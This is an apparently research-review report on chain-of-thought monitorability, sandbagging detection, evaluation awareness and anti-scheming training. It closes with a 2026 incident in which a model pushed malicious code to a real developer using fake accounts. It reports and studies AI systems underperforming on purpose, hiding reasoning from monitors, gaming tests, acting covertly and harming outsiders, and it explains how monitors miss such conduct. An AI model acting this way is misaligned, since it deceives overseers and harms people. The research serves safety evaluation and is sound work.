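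Anwar and colleagues discourage such codes by limiting how far the output after a given reasoning text can move from what the starting model would have written after the same text. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, summed over all possible outputs:

change = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

Suppose the starting model chose evenly between two outputs after some piece of reasoning, and the trained model chooses one of them 80% of the time. The change is 0.36, which is within the limits of 0.5 and 1 used in the compression experiment. If an output rises from 1% to 20%, the change is about 3.65. Giving a phrase a new meaning causes a large change because it requires outputs that the starting model would rarely have produced after that phrase. The limit works as an adjustable penalty, so it discourages private codes without ruling them out.

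Limiting the overall mix of outputs would not have this effect, because the model could still give each answer as often as before while changing which answer follows each reasoning text.

The limit still lets the model write different reasoning, and so behave differently. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to a genuine solution 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the model goes from using the better line in 20% of rollouts to 80%, genuine solutions rise from 26% to 74%, even though neither line's meaning has changed. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement. They call it revelation when the model behaves as before but its reasoning now exposes what it is doing.

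### How much the training repaired

Starting from the model with 200 steps of compression, the new training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, it recovered 42.4% and kept 82.2% of the savings. On AIME, it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%, so the share of savings lost exceeded the share of monitorability recovered. The training preserved or improved accuracy on both of these tests.

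Much of this recovery may come from longer reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded every additional token of reasoning, results in the compression experiment were competitive with their own method's. This makes the 56.3% figure weaker evidence for mutual information in particular.

Length explains much less in two other experiments, which started from models whose reasoning had become misleading. One model cheated on programming tests and rarely mentioned it, and the other denied product defects in simulated customer support. The table's last column is the rate of bad behaviour multiplied by the share of it that a monitor missed when reading only the chain of thought.

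| Model | Bad behaviour | Share the monitor caught | Bad behaviour that escaped the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85.1% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 16.7% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 33.6% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 1.7% |

In the coding experiment, a reward for length alone produced equally long reasoning, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks. In customer support, the reasoning stayed about the same length as before. Without the limit on outputs in coding, the monitor caught more hacks (54.5%) but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions, compared with 3.9% with the limit.

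Most of the improvement in coding came from the model hacking less. Even with no improvement in the monitor, the drop in hacking would have reduced the share that escaped the monitor from 85.1% to about 26%. Anwar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping reasoning texts between the starting and trained versions of the model. The trained version's reasoning led the starting version to write correct code, and training had hardly changed how the model turned a given text into code.

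The new behaviour was better than the old in this case, but the reward favours any behaviour that the reasoning predicts, good or bad. A model that openly announced its hacks could receive as much reward as one that openly solved the problems. The repair was also incomplete, since the customer-support model still denied defects in 24.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original GPT-OSS-120B.

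Results on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, are better evidence that the training made the reasoning more revealing. A 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers about as often after the training (22.8%) as before it (21.9%). But a monitor that read part of the reasoning predicted more accurately whether the answer would be safe. Its average accuracy across safe and unsafe cases rose from 64.5% to 69.8%, even though the reasoning was slightly shorter.

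### Judges, causes and selective concealment

The compression scores depend on a judge model, which may be biased. Anwar and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also score the same GPQA texts. The average gain was 0.18 to 0.19 points on the four-point scale under all three judges, and the gain was larger for the worst of four responses to each question. The gain is therefore not specific to one judge, but all three used the same rubrics, which do not test faithfulness.

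The evidence on whether training increased the reasoning's influence on the answer is mixed. For the coding and customer-support models, cutting the reasoning short changed the outcome more after training, and the reasoning agreed with the output more often. On the safety benchmarks, the measured influence did not increase, but when the model gave a safe answer, its unfinished reasoning less often contained a plan to comply with a harmful request. This improves a monitor's predictions even if the reasoning has no more influence on the answer than before.

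A harder objection is that a model that is open by default could still conceal its reasoning when it has a motive. Anwar and colleagues state that no training objective can rule this out. Their method gives the model no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. They also tested whether the training made the model better at controlling its reasoning text on request. They found no meaningful increase on GPQA after accounting for length, but this single test is limited evidence about concealment in general.

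OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that ordinary training, through reinforcement learning or model-generated data, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Developers can also overlook this control. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any other current model, and nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

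### Teaching a model to name its influences

Mutual information requires no list of behaviours to look for. *Learning to Be Monitored* more directly trains models to describe particular influences on their answers. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in one addition, which could be relevant evidence (such as a medical finding), a suggested answer, or pressure to underperform or misrepresent a fact. It then trains separate copies of each model in three ways.

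For supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model received private guidance to explain how the addition affected its answer, even when the addition had no effect. Another model screened the responses for clarity and consistency, and the student learned to write them without the guidance. For reinforcement learning, judge models scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. For distillation, the student wrote its own attempts, and a teacher with the private guidance gave feedback on them.

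On twelve test tasks, all three methods generally improved monitorability for several models and monitors, by varying amounts. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the usual corrected catch rate is only an upper limit. The researchers therefore added a lower one. If the monitor flags a share F of the hinted answers, and the hint must have caused at least a share R of them, the catch rate for answers the hint really caused satisfies:

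(F + R − 1) / R ≤ true catch rate ≤ F / R

Both limits must lie between 0 and 1. If F is 0.6 and R is 0.8, the true rate is between 50% and 75%. If training makes the model less dependent on the hint, so that R falls to 0.6 while F stays the same, the range widens in both directions, to between 33% and 100%.

Qwen3.5-4B shows the same pattern in practice. After distillation, its score on logic problems with suggested answers rose by 12.45 points when calculated from the upper limit but fell by 6.22 points when calculated from the lower limit. A developer who followed the usual practice of using only the upper limit would report a clear gain on that task without knowing whether the monitor had become better at catching hint-driven answers.

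The training data and the tests both include suggested answers, so the model may succeed partly because it has learned to comment on such cues. It could still fail to mention kinds of influence it had never practised describing. Anwar and colleagues make a related argument for their own method, noting that developers often cannot list in advance the behaviour they will need to detect.

### Compatibility with the drift theorem

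Sullivan and Koller's theorem on language drift covers only rewards for the final answer. It does not apply to a reward that depends on the reasoning text, so none of this contradicts it.

The new reward also does not guarantee human language. If a model replaced every word with an invented one and still connected each text to the same output, the mutual information would be unchanged. The limit on outputs discourages this substitution, but it depends on how the starting model responds to a text, not how a person understands it. If the starting model's language had already drifted, the training could restore missing information in wording that people cannot read. Anwar and colleagues treat illegible text as a separate problem that still needs work.

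### Whether to train the reasoning at all

One reason not to train the chain of thought to look good is that an untrained one is useful evidence of what a model is doing. Once a developer rewards the text, a good monitorability score may reflect the training more than the model's openness. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that strong benchmark results could create misplaced confidence. Google's run points to a more immediate danger, which is that penalising unwanted content stops the model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself.

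But even if developers do not train on what the reasoning says, length penalties shorten it, and the choice of training data can make it harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in leading models, some faster than the researchers expected. OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. If monitorability is declining anyway, a developer who refuses all training on the reasoning gives up a possible remedy.

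The experiments support restricting some training on written reasoning, but not banning all of it. Penalising a model for disclosing bad behaviour encourages it to stop disclosing that behaviour. Rewarding informative reasoning instead lowers the model's reward when it leaves out reasoning that would have helped predict the output. Developers who use such a reward need monitors and tests that were not used in training, and they need to measure how the model behaves separately from how openly it reports its reasoning.

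It is also unclear when in post-training the repair should happen. Anwar and colleagues have not established how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Until someone tests this, a developer would have to measure monitorability again after every later stage, including any that adds a length penalty. The researchers also expect the method to need more compute for agents that take many steps, because it has to sample and score alternative continuations.

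## Sandbagging: when a model performs below its ability

Evaluators who score accuracy, tool use and monitorability assume that the model does its best on the test. A sandbagging model instead underperforms in a way that conceals its real ability. The problem is most serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If sandbagging lowers the score, they may release the model with too few safeguards.

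### What counts as sandbagging

Suppose a model answers only 40% of the questions on such a test correctly. The low score has several possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the knowledge or skill | Teaching it something new |
| Open refusal | The model declines and says so | Testing a version without refusal training |
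| Weak elicitation | A poor prompt, missing tools or a short time limit holds the model back | A better set-up |
| Ordinary error | The model slips on questions it usually gets right | Combining several attempts |
| Sandbagging | The model could do better but presents a worse answer as its best | Removing whatever triggers the underperformance |

Testers use prompting, tooling and training to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, but they can rarely be sure they have succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore treats its capability scores as a lower bound, since more fine-tuning or longer rollouts might reveal more ability.

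Refusals are easier to correct for because testers can see them. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of ability. Anthropic runs some tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training that makes the released model refuse. But counting refusals as successes doesn't correct for wrong answers that look like honest attempts.

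A model that intends to fail but then succeeds has not sandbagged. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their chain of thought that they would underperform on coding tasks, but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that having to write valid, runnable code makes it harder to act on that intention.

### Where underperformance comes from

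In strategic underperformance, the model works out that a high score would lead to consequences that conflict with its goals, such as retraining or tighter restrictions, so it fails on purpose. A developer can also train a model to underperform, for instance to get a dangerous model past outside evaluators. Such a model doesn't need a motive or any reasoning about the test, because training has taught it when to fail.

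Developers sometimes limit a model for other reasons. In the first version of its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that measures making the model less effective at developing frontier language models "will not be visible to the user". Two days later, it revised the card to describe a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model instead. Anthropic had disclosed the original limits, which were meant to slow competitors' AI development, not to fool evaluators. But a tester who had not read the card could still have mistaken the limited performance for the model's real ability.

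Post-training can also cause underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) mentions two ways this could happen. The first is shallow unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only stops the model from showing it. The model fails a test for that knowledge and the developer concludes that it is gone, although a little fine-tuning may make the model show it again.

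The second is training against refusals. Suppose a grader gives 0 to any response that contains a refusal and 1 to everything else. A vague, half-hearted answer gets the same score as a good one, so a model that used to refuse openly can learn to comply badly instead.

Further training can hide sandbagging. As with reward hacking, penalising a model for admitting that it is holding back could remove the admission without changing the behaviour. Training may also hide sandbagging when there is no such penalty. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's control over its own chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and is fairly confident that directly grading the chain of thought was not a significant cause.

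### A model that fails without a reason

The definition is hard to apply to a model that performs badly when instructed to but shows no sign of reasoning about why. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) studies such models using a method that clinicians use to detect people who feign impairment. Someone guessing on ten-option questions should get about 10% right, so anyone who scores clearly below that must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

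*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that in a pilot with small models, none of 12 tests found a score significantly below chance. The follow-up gave three small models 2,000 ten-option questions, with and without an instruction to underperform. Two barely complied. The third, Llama-3-8B, dropped from 38.0% to 21.7% accuracy, still about twice the 10% expected from guessing.

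Llama had mostly switched to choosing by position. It answered E 51.2% of the time, and when Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter stood for a different answer, it still chose E 49.9% of the time. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was E, but only 4.3% when it was A. Its knowledge still had some influence, because if it had ignored the content, it would have been right only about half the time when the answer was E. Although its overall rate of choosing E barely changed after the rotation, it kept the same letter on only 37.3% of individual questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming a fixed preference.

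This still counts as sandbagging because the model could do better on the same questions and its answers did not reveal that it was holding back. The sandbagging was not strategic, since the prompt supplied the aim and the model apparently needed no plan beyond favouring a few letters. A definition that required a reasoned motive would exclude this model and any model that a developer had trained to fail automatically, although both would mislead a tester.

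The case also shows the limits of the clinical method, because a tester who looked only for scores below chance would have missed the underperformance. Checking how evenly the answers were spread across the letters could have revealed it. Cacioli expects that check to be less useful for more sophisticated models, which might choose wrong answers by their content.

### Five models, two phases

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe.

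Two models underperformed unless a "password" appeared in the prompt. The red team could use the passwords to prove that the hidden ability was still there, but the blue team did not have them. The other three models were benign, though two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The last two columns of the table give the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

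| Model | Actual behaviour | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. In phase 1, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. Of the five models, it classified only Oak correctly. But it was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test (92%), where Oak was not, than on the hacking exercises (75%). It also concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

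Reading transcripts led the team to miss sandbagging in some cases and wrongly suspect it in others. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes, while an automated reader treated Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science test as a possible sign that the model was deliberately controlling its score. Yew was a small model that looked larger because it had extra layers that did nothing, so the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

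Changing the prompt was no more reliable. Even prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised benign models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and Cedar improved less than some benign models.

The most promising method in phase 1 was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The team had trained it to recognise dishonesty. It gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but it also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

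In phase 2, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, then repeated the test. Cedar's scores rose above those it achieved with its password, which revealed that it was sandbagging.

The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. Demonstrations from two other tests had not improved Oak's hacking score, so the team became less suspicious of Oak and misjudged it. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single hacking transcript, its score rose by about 35 points. One correct demonstration of the right task was therefore enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models.

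Two of the blue team's five final classifications were correct, those of Cedar and Maple. This count is a coarse measure, because the team gave Maple and Oak the same probability, 49%, but was right only about Maple.

### Why removal is easier than detection

Training on one demonstration also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it. An honest reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

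Removing sandbagging only requires that no model stays below its ability, so it does no harm if an honest model improves too. Detecting sandbagging requires knowing why a score rose, and the size of the rise is a poor guide. Oak gained about 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so much of the larger gain probably did not come from undoing the sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points even though it was not sandbagging.

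Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, in the short term, developers train models on examples from the test before trusting their scores. Detection still matters, because a developer who restores the ability without finding out whether the model was sandbagging may leave the cause in place and has less evidence that the elicitation worked.

The training also has to match the task. Demonstrations from other tests hardly helped Oak, although a science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's performance improved and most scores declined. For open-ended research, developers may have no correct demonstration to train on.

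The experiment is also limited because the red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, which could then sandbag without reasoning about it in text that a monitor could read. Taylor and colleagues note that this may make them harder to detect than models that learned to sandbag by accident. They may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that sandbags to protect its own goals.

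Both sandbaggers came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a single blue team examined ten models across this game and an earlier practice round. Ten models are too few to estimate error rates or provide a statistical guarantee. In the practice round, where the red team put in little effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model, so the difficulty of detecting sandbagging depends heavily on how the models were made.

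### Underperforming during reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can restore an ability because its demonstrations show the model the correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce that behaviour itself before the algorithm can reward it. A model that deliberately failed every time could therefore keep underperforming despite the training, a strategy known as exploration hacking.

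To hide an ability throughout GRPO training, a model would have to underperform very consistently. If it succeeded in only 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. Across 1,000 groups, training would have about 77 chances to reinforce the hidden ability. GRPO reinforces these rare successes strongly.

A model might also do the opposite and perform well whenever it suspects that it is in training. There would then be nothing for training to correct, and the model could continue to sandbag elsewhere. This could defeat supervised fine-tuning as well. Taylor and colleagues raised both possibilities but did not test them. Models trained to fail by reflex may also behave differently from models that fail in order to protect a goal.

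### Changing what a model believes about the test

In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues tried to expose tendencies that a model hides when it suspects oversight. They first looked for models that did this naturally, but none of the 13 open models they tested did so reliably. For the sandbagging experiment, they used prompts to give Kimi K2.6, a large open model, a goal and a reason to conceal it.

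They then used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as if some claim were true. In most of their experiments, the claim was that nobody was monitoring the model. Sandbagging needed the opposite approach, because a model has a reason to underperform only if it believes the test matters. Kimi answered ordinary data-analysis questions with an attached note that high scores would count as evidence of a dangerous ability to sabotage research. The documents made this note more believable.

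| Response to questions with the note | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted the note and answered properly | 47% | 0% |
| Believed the note and sandbagged | 40% | 95% |
| Believed the note and answered properly | 2% | 1% |
| Other | 11% | 4% |

Overall, sandbagging rose from 43% before training to 96% after. Without the note, Kimi never sandbagged, before or after training. Among responses in which Kimi believed the note, the share that sandbagged rose only from about 95% to 99%. The documents therefore seem to have changed Kimi's beliefs far more than its willingness to sandbag.

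The hidden goal came from the researchers' prompt, so the 96% does not measure how often Kimi would sandbag on its own. A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that the method can reveal a tendency learned in training. It used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that other researchers had fine-tuned to seek reward. After the new training, this model withheld important information from a customer in 33% of unmonitored conversations, up from 9%. The ordinary GPT-OSS-120B showed no such increase, and neither did the reward-seeking version after training on unrelated documents.

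The method requires access to fine-tune the model, but it does not depend on a readable chain of thought or a realistic test. The training can also change behaviour it was supposed to leave alone. In one set of coding tasks, Kimi's cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. Haroen and colleagues warn that a negative result does not clear a model, since the documents may have failed to instil the intended belief.

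### Evidence from released models

The 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra report no confirmed case of a released model sandbagging without being prompted to.

For the June card, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of deliberate underperformance or other strange behaviour. A researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold. In six, the model considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort, and in a seventh, it declined to game a benchmark.

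The other two come closest to unprompted sandbagging. During a hazardous biology task, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying weights with Fable 5, wrote that it would not try very hard at one part. Anthropic could not tell whether the resulting work was any worse than usual. In an excerpt Anthropic published, the model openly mentioned the weakness in its final answer. Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging, but acknowledged that the helpful-only version's hesitation made its test results somewhat less certain.

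In September, Anthropic graded 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and its helpful-only version, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Anthropic also found no cases when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

OpenAI's card includes a related finding from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying labels is better described as sabotage than sandbagging because it misrepresents the data, not the model's ability, but it shows that a model can deliberately do bad work without being told to.

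The absence of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic mainly checked by reading transcripts, and that kind of check failed to detect Cedar. Reading transcripts is more likely to catch sandbagging when a model tends to reveal its intentions. Mythos 5 mentioned a secret side task in nearly every attempt that included visible reasoning, despite instructions not to. Mythos 5.1 has more control over its reasoning text, which Anthropic regards as weak evidence that it is harder to monitor.

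In a more direct test of whether a model could hide sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a software-engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging, and Sol did not sandbag even when told to.

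Telling Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning did not make its sandbagging harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stresses that these findings come mainly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they do not indicate how often it would sandbag on its own. But the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the sandbagging on WMDP by either model, even when the instructions did not mention evasion. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company probably could not catch it reliably.

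## Awareness of being tested or trained

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. A model needs this awareness to underperform strategically, or sandbag. But awareness alone is not sandbagging, because a model may identify a question as coming from a benchmark and still answer as well as it can.

OpenAI and Apollo Research use a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about graders, rewards or observers that are not part of the task as described. A coding agent that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work is metagaming, even if it never considers whether the job is real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, prefer the broader term partly because models often use "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. A model can also correctly identify a safety test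 but wrongly conclude that it must obey a dangerous instruction to pass.

### Noticing, saying and acting

A model can notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting on it. Researchers check whether a model has noticed by asking it afterwards what the task was for, or by looking for signs of awareness in its internal activity. They check whether it says so by searching its chain of thought. They can test whether it acts on the belief only by changing the belief, keeping the task the same and comparing the behaviour.

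These measures can give very different results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 simulated hacking challenges at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The challenges were really tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its chains of thought, but when asked afterwards, it named alignment testing as a purpose of the task 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so that figure may overstate how often the model had noticed while working.

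According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark recognised in its chain of thought that it was being tested. It named Apollo and METR, two organisations that test models, and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (traps set to tempt a model). It still took covert actions, and it sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) to preserve its deployment.

### How reinforcement learning increased metagaming

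Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming through the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They compared early and late checkpoints from one stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training, then examined the released model. An automated grader checked each chain of thought for metagaming. Graders written for particular tests checked for narrower signs, such as reasoning about what would earn a reward.

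The share of alignment-test rollouts in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stretch of training contained no alignment tasks. On hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task. When asked to tell real transcripts from test ones, the model did not become significantly better, which suggests that its tendency to reason about tests changed more than its ability to recognise them.

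Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives mattered more. In another test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. There was no such increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

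Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward. That would fit how GRPO works, since it reinforces any habit that regularly accompanies success. An agent that thinks about what hidden tests might check will probably write better code, even without cheating. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks. But the habit also showed up in the model's actions. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work with OpenAI, Hobbhahn describes the late checkpoint regularly searching its files for the script that would grade it.

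Such reasoning is hard to count because the vocabulary changed during training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to graders or overseers outside the task, and the researchers found them only through extensive manual review. A keyword search would have missed much of the rise in such reasoning.

Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons in the log test or had learned not to write the metagaming down.

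Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025, Schoen and other researchers at Apollo and OpenAI published a study in which they trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read a policy against scheming and reason about it before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly falsifying a log, fell from 13% to 0.4% of alignment tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models' greater awareness of being tested may have confounded the results.

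The researchers edited the model's reasoning to see whether its belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. So the belief affected behaviour, although neither edit changed it completely. Hobbhahn suggests that deleting the visible sentences may leave the belief intact elsewhere in the network.

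The training had also at least doubled evaluation awareness in some cases. Awareness rose even though the researchers had filtered out training examples that mentioned being tested. How much of the improvement this could explain depends on a simple average:

overall rate = share aware × rate when aware + share unaware × rate when unaware

If o3 was aware of being tested in 20% of rollouts before the training and never acted covertly in those, its overall rate of 13% means it acted covertly in 16.25% of the rest. If the training only doubled awareness to 40%, the overall rate would fall to about 9.8%. For the rate to fall to 0.4%, the model would have to be aware in about 97.5% of rollouts. The 20% is an assumption, but for any plausible starting point, a doubling of written awareness explains only a small part of the thirtyfold fall. Awareness that the model never wrote down could explain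 more, and the edited transcripts cannot rule that out.

### Later models

Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become stronger during alignment training, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. He attributes this model's awareness of being tested mainly to alignment training, whereas o3's grew during training for capability. In Claude Opus 4.5, awareness rose to a similar level under a different training procedure. Hobbhahn therefore expects it to emerge by default in models trained with modern reinforcement learning.

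Anthropic now also looks for awareness that a model doesn't express. An investigator with access to internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it 6 or more out of 10 if awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the share of transcripts that reached this score: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that is often aware of tests but acts the same either way would be less of a problem than one that is rarely aware but changes its behavior completely when it is.

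### The July 2026 incident

Mythos 5 is a harder case because it correctly recognised that it was in a test but misjudged who else was part of it. In July 2026, UK AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

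In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then guessed that the target system downloaded software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and picked a project whose developer had no connection to the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and pressed for its approval by email and through fake accounts. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The developer never approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

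In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it sincerely believed they were simulated, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code, using the summary of earlier work that the scaffold gives a model when its context fills up. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the situation.

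With about four added facts about the target, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 added facts, it attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 attempts. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary reduced this to 3 of 25. The three remaining cases are troubling, although a developer would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request.

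The model's arguments were poor as well. When asked whether the developer was real, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign of simulation in 90% of answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers it treated dates in 2026 as suspicious, although the year was 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model complete its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They could not test this explanation because they lacked the necessary details of Anthropic's training.

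Like Mythos 5, the models Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

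### Why newer models attacked less

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model might attack an outsider. Each rollout began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, but with no such attack under way.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
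| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate can have causes other than restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked impractical, and Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 rollouts. Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of rollouts that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its target is fake, but it may hold back if it suspects an alignment test.

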